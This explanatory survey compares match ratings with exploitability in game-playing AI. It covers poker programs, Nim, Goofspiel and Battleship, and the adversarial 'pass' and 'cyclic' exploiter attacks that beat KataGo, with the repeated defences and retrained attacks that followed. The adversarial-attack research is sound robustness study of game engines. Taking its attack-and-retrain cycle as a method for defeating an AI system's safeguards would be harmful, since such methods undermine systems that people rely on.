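Tseng and colleagues usually report the compute used to train an exploiter as a percentage of the compute used to train its victim. For successful attacks on KataGo and their own hardened versions of it, the figure was between 5% and 26%. It depends on whether earlier training is counted. They also trained a new Go program with a different network design, using 563 V100 GPU-days, and then beat it with an exploiter trained from an older one. Including the older exploiter's training, the attack took 2,632 GPU-days, or 467% of the victim's training. The additional training alone took about 410 GPU-days, or 73%, and is all that an attacker who can download the older exploiter needs.

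The third measure, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly the victim's win rate against an exploiter rises as the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself fixed at 512 visits. If the victim needs more search to beat the exploiter than to beat the copy, extra search isn't correcting the weakness. This was the case for their strongest exploiters.

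The three measures can give conflicting results for the same attack. One exploiter tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing, a blunder that a human would easily avoid. Training it took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo. The exploiter won 91% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but much less often when KataGo searched more. KataGo was not robust to this attack by the first two measures, but it was fairly robust by the third.

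## Poker and small games, where both numbers can be computed

Timbers and colleagues report that a computer can find the exact best response to a Leduc poker policy in about 30 microseconds. The same calculation for limit hold'em takes about a day on 72 processors. In these games, researchers can compare how a program does in matches with how much it could lose to a best response.

Each measurement limits the other. Suppose programs A and B play many hands and swap seats after each one. A cannot win more from B than B's best response would, and it cannot lose more than its own best response would win from it:

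−(exploitability of A) ≤ A's average winnings against B ≤ exploitability of B

If A is almost unexploitable, no opponent can beat it by much on average. If both programs are highly exploitable, almost any result is possible, so a close match is no evidence that either is hard to exploit.

### The 2010 computer poker competition

Developers have entered programs in the Annual Computer Poker Competition since 2006, and in the early years they could judge them only by match results. Johanson and colleagues then computed the exact exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 limit hold'em event. The table gives these values and each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant, all in mbb/g.

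| Program | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Four programs lost 9 mbb/g or less to Rockhopper, a small margin compared with the 50 mbb/g that a strong human player aims to win. Yet their exploitability ranges from 135 to 399 mbb/g. Rockhopper is more than twice as exploitable as either version of Hyperborean. By the inequality above, Rockhopper could have done anything from losing 300 mbb/g to winning 135 mbb/g against Hyperborean.IRO, and it won 3 mbb/g.

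The match results still gave some indication of exploitability. GS6.IRO and Littlerock, which lost most heavily to Rockhopper, are among the three most exploitable programs. All seven are also less exploitable than a player who folds every hand, which loses 750 mbb/g, or one who always calls, which can lose 1,163 mbb/g.

PULPO, the second most exploitable program, won the competition's other event, which ranked programs by their total winnings against all the entrants. Its developers had not aimed for an unexploitable policy. PULPO always makes the same move in the same situation, which makes it easier to exploit but wins more from weak opponents. A rating that averages results over a pool also rewards this kind of play.

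### Training on a simplified game

Limit hold'em was too large to solve in 2010, so most developers solved a simplified version, called an abstraction, which groups the possible hands and treats all hands in a group as the same. A solver such as CFR finds a near-equilibrium policy for this smaller game, and the program then plays that policy in the real one.

Sorting hands into more groups makes the simplified game resemble the real one more closely, but it does not guarantee a less exploitable policy. Waugh and others found in 2009 that splitting groups more finely in a toy poker game could make the result much more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues looked for the same effect in limit hold'em and didn't find it. They tried four ways of grouping hands, each at several sizes, and larger versions were less exploitable in all four. The University of Alberta's own entries also became steadily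 less exploitable from 2007 to 2010 as their simplified games grew. Tournament results had suggested progress over the same period, so here tournament performance and exploitability did improve together.

Johanson and colleagues ran CFR for billions of rounds on two simplified games of equal size. Exploitability inside the simplified game keeps falling as CFR runs. In the real game, it dropped quickly at first, then rose slowly and steadily for the rest of the run. They compare this to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data.

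Rock-paper-scissors shows how this can happen. Suppose the simplified game leaves out scissors, so its equilibrium is to play paper every time. The solver starts with half rock and half paper and gradually moves towards paper.

| Share of paper | Exploitability without scissors | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 67% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.60 |
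| 100% | 0 | 1 |

At first, playing more paper lowers exploitability in both games, because the best reply is paper, which beats rock. Once paper makes up more than two-thirds of the policy, scissors becomes the best reply in the full game. The solver's game leaves out scissors, so the solver keeps replacing rock with paper, even though rock protected the policy against scissors. In poker, the missing replies are those that treat two hands in the same group differently.

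Matches between poker programs may not reveal this problem, because opponents that also group their hands may not make the distinctions needed to exploit it.

### No-limit hold'em

In no-limit hold'em, developers have to simplify the bets as well as the cards, and the gap between match results and exploitability was much larger. The top three programs in the 2016 competition were very close. Slumbot, in second place, lost 12 mbb/g to the winner, Baby Tartanian8, and Act1, in third, lost an average of 17 mbb/g to the other two.

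Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot, Act1 and two older University of Alberta programs with local best response, the exploiter that looks one move ahead. The table shows how much it won, in mbb/g, when it could only check, call or fold, and when it could use the set of bets that worked best against each program.

| Program | Exploiter never bets | Best set of bets |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 5,062 |
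| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 3,302 |

With 97.5% confidence, each of the four programs has an exploitability above 3,180 mbb/g, more than four times what a player loses by folding every hand. Even an opponent that never bets would beat them by hundreds of mbb/g, while the top programs in the competition differed by less than 20 mbb/g. Act1 finished behind Slumbot but was the least exploitable of the four by this test.

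Most of the losses came from grouping the cards rather than from unfamiliar bet sizes. The exploiter still won over 4,700 mbb/g from each of the Hyperborean programs when it used only bet sizes they had trained with. Lisý and Bowling also tested a program that did not group cards. To keep the computation manageable, it was trained with only one bet size besides going all-in, and the exploiter beat it by 2,403 mbb/g using other bets.

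The program has to treat a bet size its strategy doesn't cover as one that it does. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips and the strategy covers a bet of 100, which the program should call half the time. An opponent with an unbeatable hand bets 200 instead, and the program treats this as 100. The opponent wins the pot every time and an extra 200 half the time, for an average of 200 chips. The safe response to a bet of 200 is to call only a third of the time, which would have limited the opponent to an average of 167.

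*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids both kinds of simplification as far as it can. Each time it acts, the program uses CFR to solve the current situation a few moves deep, rather than storing a complete policy. Beyond that depth, a neural network trained on millions of randomly generated poker situations estimates how much each hand is worth. To keep these separate solutions consistent, the program tracks the probabilities of its own possible hands and a limit on what the opponent could win with each of theirs.

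Moravčík and colleagues prove a bound for this method:

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

Here ε is the largest error in the network's estimates, T is the number of CFR rounds, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. Better estimates and more rounds lower the bound on exploitability. But the proof assumes that the solver considers every possible bet, so the bound does not cover the version that played matches. That version considered only a few bets so that it could act within seconds.

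In late 2016, 33 professionals played 44,852 hands against DeepStack and lost an average of 492 mbb/g. Of the 11 who completed the full 3,000 hands, ten lost by a statistically significant margin. In 2015, a team of professionals had beaten the program Claudico by 91 mbb/g. By the inequality, the DeepStack result shows that the professionals were highly exploitable, but it puts no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability.

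The stronger evidence is that local best response lost to DeepStack in all four settings Moravčík and colleagues report, by 383 to 775 mbb/g. With each of the same settings it beat Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1, by 407 to 4,675 mbb/g, so a faulty attack is unlikely to explain the losses. Local best response can still miss weaknesses. It lost to the program that did not group cards when it could use only the bet sizes that program knew. Moravčík and colleagues conclude only that finding DeepStack's flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

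### Learning agents in small games

Training does not always make a policy less exploitable than random play. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent for 100,000 games of Leduc poker with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. An exact best response won an average of 4.78 chips from the agent, summed over both seats, and 4.74 from a player who chose moves at random. Halving these sums gives exploitabilities of 2.39 and 2.37, while a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1. The result was similar in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, where the sums were 1.58 for the agent and 1.56 for random play.

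Against a nearly unexploitable policy computed by CFR+, the Leduc agent lost only 0.72 chips a game. From this match alone, a developer could tell that the agent was weak, but not that it could lose more than three times as much to another opponent.

In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) use rock-paper-scissors to show how ordinary learning methods can make a safe policy worse. They started a policy at the equilibrium, which plays each move a third of the time, and trained it with REINFORCE, which makes moves more likely when they have led to good results. The policy always drifted away from the equilibrium. A larger bonus for playing randomly slowed the drift but didn't stop it. Any policy breaks even against a copy of itself in this game, so a match between two copies would not show the change.

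Other work suggests that simple methods can do much better with the right settings. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) compared seven methods in 7,000 training runs. It introduced programs that compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of situations each, including phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players can't see their opponent's marks. Methods based on fictitious play, CFR or a related procedure called double oracle did not outperform general-purpose methods such as PPO.

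Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers underrated the general methods by tuning them badly, partly by giving too little reward for randomness. If so, self-play in these games need not produce exploitable policies. How strongly training discourages predictable play can matter more than whether the method comes from game theory.

### Nim

In Nim, the correct move is always known, so Zhou and Riis could check whether a rising self-play rating meant more correct play. The rule is to write the heap sizes in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every count even.

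The five-heap Nim game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, or 0001, 0011, 0101, 0111 and 1001 in binary. The first and last columns have an odd number of ones. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes both counts even, and it is the only winning first move.

Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on games with five, six and seven heaps. They tracked its self-play rating and how often the network correctly judged who was winning.

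| Heaps | Possible positions | Self-play Elo rating | Correct judgements of who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | rose quickly | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | rose more slowly | just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | rose, then stalled after about 420 rounds | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the rating climbed for hundreds of rounds even though the network judged positions no better than a coin flip and its preferred moves were barely more accurate than random ones. The program could still gain rating against its earlier versions because its search can solve short endgames, and any small improvement helps against opponents that play the opening just as badly.

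A program can misjudge positions without doing any worse against a best response, so the accuracy figures don't measure exploitability. In the five-heap game, the network put 97.4% of its probability on a losing move when the heaps were 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, and the search had not corrected the error after more than four million simulations. An opponent who moves first can create this position right away by taking two counters from the heap of 7. But the first player can always win this game with perfect play, so when the program moves second, it would lose to a best response even without this error.

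Exploitability here depends on whether the program wins when it moves first. With five heaps, it gave the winning first move a probability of 97.9%, but Zhou and Riis did not check its play against every reply. With seven heaps, they report that the search had found none of the three winning first moves after more than four million simulations. A program that always opens with a losing move loses to a perfect opponent whether it moves first or second, so its exploitability is ½, the maximum, however high its rating.

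Zhou and Riis ran two control experiments on five-heap Nim. When they replaced the neural network with a lookup table, the table chose correct moves about twice as often. When they changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps, which meant correct play no longer depended on whether a number was odd or even, the network learned the best strategy within ten rounds of training. They conclude that the main obstacle was the network's difficulty in learning the odd-even rule, not self-play itself. Chess and Go positions don't usually depend on such a rule, so the Nim result shows what a rating can fail to reflect, but not how often this happens in other games.

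### Goofspiel and Battleship

Holeček and Lisý directly compared match results with estimated exploitability in two larger games, Battleship on a five-by-five board and Goofspiel with 13 cards. In Goofspiel, players bid for prize cards by each secretly playing a card from their hand.

The experiment compared five variants. Two were the training methods RNaD and MMD, which limit how far a policy can move from a reference policy during learning. Two more ran these methods inside the paper's own system, NashDreamer, which learns a simulation of the game and lets the agent practise in it. The fifth was RNaD with a store of past games to learn from again. Each variant was trained ten times, and each pairing of training runs played a million games in each seat.

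Computing exact best responses in these games is infeasible, so Holeček and Lisý trained ten exploiters against each agent from each seat. They estimated the agent's exploitability by adding up the best exploiter's winnings from each seat. These estimates are lower bounds, but they can reasonably be compared because every exploiter had the same training budget. The table gives each variant's average score against the other four and its estimated exploitability at the end of training.

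| Method | Goofspiel: average score | Goofspiel: exploitability | Battleship: average score | Battleship: exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNaD | 58% | 0.356 | 53% | 1.155 |
| RNaD in NashDreamer | 57% | 0.168 | 62% | 1.169 |
| RNaD with stored games | 52% | 0.499 | 48% | 1.223 |
| MMD | 42% | 0.732 | 40% | 1.022 |
| MMD in NashDreamer | 41% | 0.763 | 48% | 0.817 |

In Goofspiel, the two rankings are almost the same, except at the top. The NashDreamer version of RNaD tied with plain RNaD in direct play, winning 49.7% of the games, but the exploiters won about twice as much from plain RNaD as from the NashDreamer version. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the exploiters scored an estimated 59% against plain RNaD and 54% against the NashDreamer version.

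Match results also reflected little of the progress during training. Between the first and last of three checkpoints, the exploitability estimate fell from 0.742 to 0.356 for plain RNaD and from 0.469 to 0.168 for the NashDreamer version. Their results against each other stayed within half a percentage point of 50%, and plain RNaD's score against MMD stayed at about 63%.

In Battleship, head-to-head results and exploitability rank the variants differently. RNaD in NashDreamer beat every other variant but was the second most exploitable, while MMD lost to every other variant but was the second least exploitable. The ten training runs of each variant varied considerably, so small differences in exploitability, such as 1.155 against 1.169, are not meaningful, but the gap between RNaD and the least exploitable variant is much larger.

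### When the two numbers agree

The inequality at the start of this section accounts for much of this pattern. A program that is almost unexploitable can't lose by a significant margin, so it will be at or near the top in direct play too. The essentially solved policy for limit hold'em, for example, can lose at most about a thousandth of a big blind per hand to any opponent. Rudolph and colleagues similarly say that in complex games, low exploitability, even if it isn't zero, tends to go with reliable winning.

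In Goofspiel, the best agents were fairly close to unexploitable, and they beat the much more exploitable ones. In Battleship, the exploiters would score between 70% and 81% against all five variants, under the same assumption about wins and losses. Matches between such agents can go either way because each has large weaknesses that the others may or may not exploit. The same was true of the 2016 poker programs, which differed by less than 20 mbb/g in matches but were each exploitable for more than 3,000 mbb/g.

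Exploitability also depends on how a program is made stronger. When Alberta's developers used larger simplified games, they reduced the errors that a best response exploits, and exploitability fell. Running the solver for longer on the same simplified game eventually raised exploitability, because it optimized the program's play against opponents with the same restrictions.

A developer still can't infer low exploitability from match results alone. Rudolph and colleagues also object to match results because program A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, and because researchers don't use a common set of opponents.

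### Safe play and winning play

An almost unexploitable policy wins reliably, but it often wins much less than it could. In the Leduc match, the CFR+ policy won 0.72 chips a game from the A2C agent, 30% of what a best response would have won. In Liar's Dice, it won 87% of what a best response would have. Timbers and colleagues attribute the shortfall to equilibrium play in general rather than to CFR+.

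The earlier poker example, where 40% of the opponent's bets are bluffs, shows why. Always calling earns an average of 20 chips per bet. The safe player calls only half the time, so it earns 10. The safe player's frequencies don't depend on the opponent's mistakes, so a mistake loses the opponent chips only to the extent that those frequencies happen to exploit it.

Winning more from a weak opponent can make a player more exploitable. Against the earlier rock-paper-scissors player, who plays rock half the time, always playing paper wins 0.3 points a game. A player could instead choose paper with probability *q* and otherwise play the equilibrium strategy. This wins 0.3*q* points a game from the weak opponent but loses *q* points a game to someone who always plays scissors. With *q* at 0.2, the player earns 0.06 points a game and has an exploitability of 0.2.

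This trade-off applies to a player who starts from an equilibrium. Real programs may be able to win more and become less exploitable at the same time. For a 2008 match against human professionals, the Alberta group gave its program Polaris several aggressive strategies, meant to win more from opponents who make mistakes. The group computed them by changing the payoffs in the simplified game. One, called Orange, learned as if every win paid 7% extra. In theory, this should have made Orange more exploitable than the ordinary strategy from a simplified game of the same size.

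It was slightly less exploitable, at 227 mbb/g against 235. In a smaller simplified game, a 4% bonus for the winner lowered exploitability from 267 to 261. Johanson and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that the extra aggression may hide some of the errors caused by grouping hands.

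## Go: how superhuman programs were beaten

In poker, researchers can compare a program's match results with its losses to an exact best response. Go is too large for that, so the evidence on KataGo's exploitability comes from attacks on the program and attempts to repair it.

Wang and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022, which had been trained for more than 15,000 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one Nvidia V100 graphics processor running for a day). An early KataGo with only 513 GPU-days of training had already beaten ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

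### The pass attack

The first exploiter in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search.

The exploiter won through the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which suit computers because they need no judgement, each player gets a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that connects only to their stones. Empty points that connect to both colours count for nobody. The exploiter took one corner for itself and scattered stones through the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured those stones but passed instead, and the exploiter passed too. Because the stones were still on the board, most of KataGo's territory did not count.

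Human players scoring this game would agree that the scattered stones were dead, take them off the board and give KataGo an easy win. Some Go players therefore suspected that KataGo had passed because it was following human customs, in which case the exploiter had won on a technicality.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional features for human-style play, and that the network receives the rules in force as part of its input. KataGo trained on many rule sets, and the one used in these games made up a larger share than any other. KataGo's developer, David Wu, put that share at a few percent, or between 10% and 20% counting rule sets that differ only in details irrelevant to this attack. Since KataGo lost under rules it had trained on, and exploitability is defined for a game with particular rules, the reply is enough to establish exploitability. It doesn't show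 that KataGo misunderstood the position, and a person looking at the final position would say that it hadn't.

The attack also hardly worked once KataGo searched. At 8 visits, the exploiter won 15% of its games, or 88% if it ran KataGo's full search to predict each reply. Both settings are far below superhuman strength.

The repair was a hand-written rule that lets KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory it would keep even if it passed for the rest of the game. The patched program won all 1,000 games against the pass exploiter.

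The patch made KataGo slightly weaker in normal play. Against the unpatched version, it won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 visits each, a deficit of about 30 Elo points. One likely reason is that Go has positions where whichever side moves first loses stones, and a program that is not allowed to pass can be forced to make such a move. KataGo's old promotion test required 100 wins in 200 games, and the patched version would have failed it nearly nine times in ten. A developer who kept only changes that passed the test would probably have rejected a patch that stopped an exploiter with a 99.9% win rate.

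### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second exploiter against a version of KataGo patched to stop the passing trick. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Its method doesn't depend on the scoring rules.

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent can't fill both. The exploiter first gets a small group to survive inside KataGo's area. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring, and the exploiter then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could usually save the ring if it reacted in time, but its network evaluates the ring as safe, so it plays elsewhere. The exploiter then fills the last empty point next to the ring, captures all of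 its stones and wins the game.

During most of such a game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The exploiter's estimates change much more slowly and are less confident.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the exploiter from winning. The table shows the exploiter's win rates against the unpatched 2022 network and the exploitability each one implies.

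| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% | about 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | at least 0.47 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | at least 0.32 |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | at least 0.22 |

With 50 games, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, so the exploiter very probably wins more than half the time even when KataGo uses ten million visits. That much search takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, and ELF OpenGo's developers used about a hundredth as much in their games against professionals. The falling win rate may mean that KataGo becomes less exploitable with more search, or only that this exploiter, which trained against at most 131,072 visits, is less suited to higher visit counts.

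The exploiter searches very little. It did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, and more search didn't help and may have hurt, so it doesn't win by reading further ahead than KataGo. Its strategy also isn't easy to script. Wang and colleagues tried several simple hand-coded strategies, and none worked well against the patched program, although one won almost half its games as White against the unpatched one.

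The exploiter played the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server, and even novices beat it, so it doesn't beat superhuman programs by being the better player.

### Other programs and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in two other programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. They ran the exploiter against both without further training, using KataGo's network to guess their replies. It won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo and 6.1% against Leela Zero. Even these few wins are notable, because a player that loses to novices should never beat a program that beats champions. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the site where the researchers published the games, lists 80,000 simulated lines per move for ELF OpenGo and up to 40,000 visits for Leela Zero, so neither was short of search.

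A person could also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player and one of the researchers, studied the exploiter's games and then played without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on KGS. He even won after letting the bot place nine stones before the game began. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that head start would beat practically anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move.

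According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Pelrine slowly built the outer ring while playing in the corners to distract the program, and KataGo did not react even when the ring was nearly complete. He described the method as not trivial but not very difficult to learn. Other players have since repeated it against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's closed program FineArt.

The hand-played wins show that the cyclic attack is easier to repeat than to find. Finding it took 2,223 GPU-days and access to KataGo's network. A good amateur can repeat it by hand after some practice, even against a program whose network they have never seen.

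### Weaknesses at different stages of training

The exploiter trained against three successively later KataGo networks. It started with network 39, an early one, moved on to network 127, from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and finished with the 2022 network. Wang and colleagues saved versions of the exploiter during training and tested them against all three networks, with KataGo playing without search.

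| Exploiter | Against network 39 | Against network 127 | Against the 2022 network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, trained on network 39 | works | works poorly | works poorly |
| Final version, trained up to the 2022 network | works poorly | works | works |

The top row shows the hoped-for result. Network 39 had a weakness that more self-play had removed by network 127, or at least that exploiter could no longer use it.

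The bottom row is harder to reconcile with the idea that self-play only removes weaknesses. If that were true, the newest network's weaknesses would all be old ones, and an exploiter that beat it should also beat its weaker ancestors. The final exploiter beat network 127 but not network 39, so KataGo seems to have become vulnerable to this attack somewhere between the two, as it grew stronger.

Wang and colleagues conclude more cautiously that different checkpoints have their own vulnerabilities. The bottom row may also have another explanation. The exploiter needs KataGo to build the ring, and a weaker network may make different moves and never form one. Network 39 might misjudge rings just as badly if somebody trained an exploiter to steer it into one. In that case, self-play taught KataGo a style of play that lets an opponent exploit a misjudgement it already had.

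Under either interpretation, exploitability does not necessarily fall as the rating rises. The exploiter moved on to the next network only after reaching a set win rate against the current one, so each network lost regularly to an opponent trained to beat it, although the exploit was not always the same.

### KataGo's own repair

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers responded to the attack by adding the seeded training games mentioned earlier. They limited these to 0.08% of training games to protect KataGo's strength in normal games.

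The repair stopped the existing exploiter, which by May 2023 lost all 50 test games against a new KataGo network that searched only 32 positions per move. This result puts the exploiter's true win rate below about 6% with 95% confidence.

Wang and colleagues then trained the exploiter for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute used for the original attack. Its win rate recovered to 47% over 400 games at 4,096 visits, and it won 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings of stones, though it set them up slightly differently.

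A 47% win rate proves that the network still couldn't judge rings reliably, because an opponent this bad at ordinary Go has no other way to win, but it is too low to prove any exploitability. Retraining the attack also took more computation per point of win rate than the original attack. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much computation to be practical.

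### Three defences, attacked again

Tseng and colleagues tested that hope on later KataGo networks and on two defences of their own.

KataGo's developers kept adding starting positions, some of them from online players who had found new kinds of ring, until a few tenths of a percent of self-play games began from them. Tseng and colleagues tested the strongest network from the end of 2023 and another from May 2024, both of which had trained on such positions more than twice as much as the May 2023 network. The original exploiter no longer won any games, but retraining it with 8% of the computation spent on the defended program raised its win rate to 92%.

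One retrained exploiter won 65% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from those games to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then retrained once more, and the resulting exploiter won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. The ring was longer and larger than in the original attack.

They looked for other kinds of weakness by starting from a very early version of the exploiter, which hadn't yet learned to build rings. This produced the attack described earlier, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. KataGo plays as if it could take one stone back, but the capture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. Meanwhile, one of the exploiter's dead groups comes back to life. The blunder is odd because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and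 the exchange would not have helped KataGo even without the rule.

Tseng and colleagues used a more aggressive version of the defence. In each of the nine rounds described earlier, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest exploiter. They accepted that this might make KataGo somewhat weaker in normal play.

Each new version of KataGo soon beat the exploiter it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the exploiters from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. The exploiters usually beat all the older versions of KataGo. So these weaknesses behaved like a list that gets shorter as each one is fixed, unlike those in the tests with network 39. But all nine versions descended from one strong network, and every exploiter used some form of the ring.

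The last exploiter still won 42% of its games against the last KataGo at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much computation as its target. A fresh exploiter, trained without playing the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits for less than 5% of the computation. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training didn't raise that rate. The original exploiter had quickly gone from beating weak settings of the undefended KataGo to beating strong ones, so the nine rounds gave some protection to a program that searches deeply.

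KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer combined information mainly from neighbouring points on the board. Wu had suggested that such a network learns to judge from local patterns whether a group is safe, and that this fails when the group is a large ring. The other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably had convolutional networks too. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, whose layers can directly relate any two parts of the board. They estimate that it plays at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

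The transformer had the same weakness. The original KataGo exploiter, without retraining, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A retrained exploiter won 78% at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board. This is strong evidence against network design as the cause, though Tseng and colleagues leave open that a much deeper transformer might do better.

The table sets the three defences side by side. The costs are shares of the computation spent on the defended program.

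| Defence | Cost of a successful attack | Best exploiter's win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 8% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 73%, or 467% with the older exploiter's training | 78% |

The transformer seems to take the most computation to attack, relative to its own training, only because it was trained with less than 4% of KataGo's computation. It has the worst win rate of the three defences at high search. The exploiter of the nine-round defence wins 42% of its games at that much search, too few to prove that the defence is exploitable there, but the defence still makes the blunder behind those wins.

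### Why the repairs don't finish the job

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours the attacker, even though over the nine rounds they spent 18 times as much computation on training exploiters as on training KataGo to resist them. Defending against one known exploiter takes little computation, but the defender has to be ready for every exploiter that anyone might train. A KataGo that had learned to handle one kind of ring still fell for the next, although the variations look almost the same to a human player.

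They think faster methods of finding attacks could shift it by letting a developer train against far more of them. Training methods that generalise better could also shift it, by letting a program learn the idea of a ring from a few examples. They don't report a method of either kind.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, gives a similar account in an undated Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A false eye is one that the opponent can eventually force the group to fill in. As a rule of thumb, an eye is usually false if the opponent holds two or more of the four points diagonal to it. In a group that loops back on itself, two eyes that look false by this rule can both be real, because the stones around each eye are connected through the rest of the loop. Human players also get this wrong at first, but they usually understand once someone explains it. Wu thinks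 a network trained on few such groups applies what works for ordinary ones.

Wu reports that adding examples by hand has fixed the great majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge. But whether a ring survives depends on the number of empty points around each group, which of those points the two sides share, the size of the eyes, and any other groups involved in the fight. There are too many combinations to cover, so the network will still misjudge some large rings with an unlucky mix of features. "From a fundamental research perspective, the issue is still unsolved," Wu told the interviewer.

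This is a developer's judgement, not a measurement. Tseng and colleagues published win rates only for networks up to May 2024, and those rates may not apply to the transformer networks that KataGo introduced in 2026. Their experiment with a vision transformer gives some reason to expect the same weakness in KataGo's transformers, but their transformer had no training on seeded positions, while KataGo's networks have had years of it.

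### The human matches of 2026

Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo for the first time in July 2026, winning two games of a three-game series in Seoul. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, instead of the one that Black usually places.

*第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), from the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, describes the conditions. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, had 20 seconds a move and could not compute while Shin was thinking. Shin lost the first game on 17 July. KataGo's opening moves surprised him, and he said afterwards that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves. He then made a small mistake at move 90 that lost him the game.

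For the second game, on 19 July, he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled much of the board early. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he wanted to leave KataGo less room to catch up. The two stones were worth about 17 points, and he aimed to keep as many of those points as he could. He won by 4.5 points after 299 moves, though at one stage he thought he was losing.

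Shin Jin-seo won the deciding game against KataGo on 21 July by 11.5 points. The Seoul daily 서울신문 credits his strategy of avoiding fights and collecting territory in *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first human to win a series against KataGo.

The result was a surprise. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on Korean press reports, says that KataGo had dominated its earlier two-stone games against professionals and that most people in the Go world had expected Shin to win one game at best. It also puts Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%. Such figures normally come from a Go program and assume that both sides will play the way the program does. Professionals who took two stones had still mostly lost, so the 99% was no guide to how a human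 would do.

Three games are weak evidence about KataGo's average strength against Shin. Shin won two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99% for Shin's true win rate. The games are even weaker evidence about KataGo's exploitability, because Shin wasn't playing like a cyclic attacker. Shin played sound Go and tried to keep the game simple, so that a stronger opponent would have fewer chances to gain ground, whereas a cyclic attacker plays badly by normal standards and deliberately builds up a large, complicated fight.

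Pelrine gave KataGo nine stones and won. Shin, a much stronger player, took two stones and lost one game in three. The eleven-stone difference is a rough comparison between what an opponent can achieve by knowing KataGo's weakness and what the best human achieved by playing well. The games were years apart, and the hardware, time limits and networks differed, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Tseng and colleagues report that a human expert could also carry out their attacks on the repaired KataGo networks by hand.

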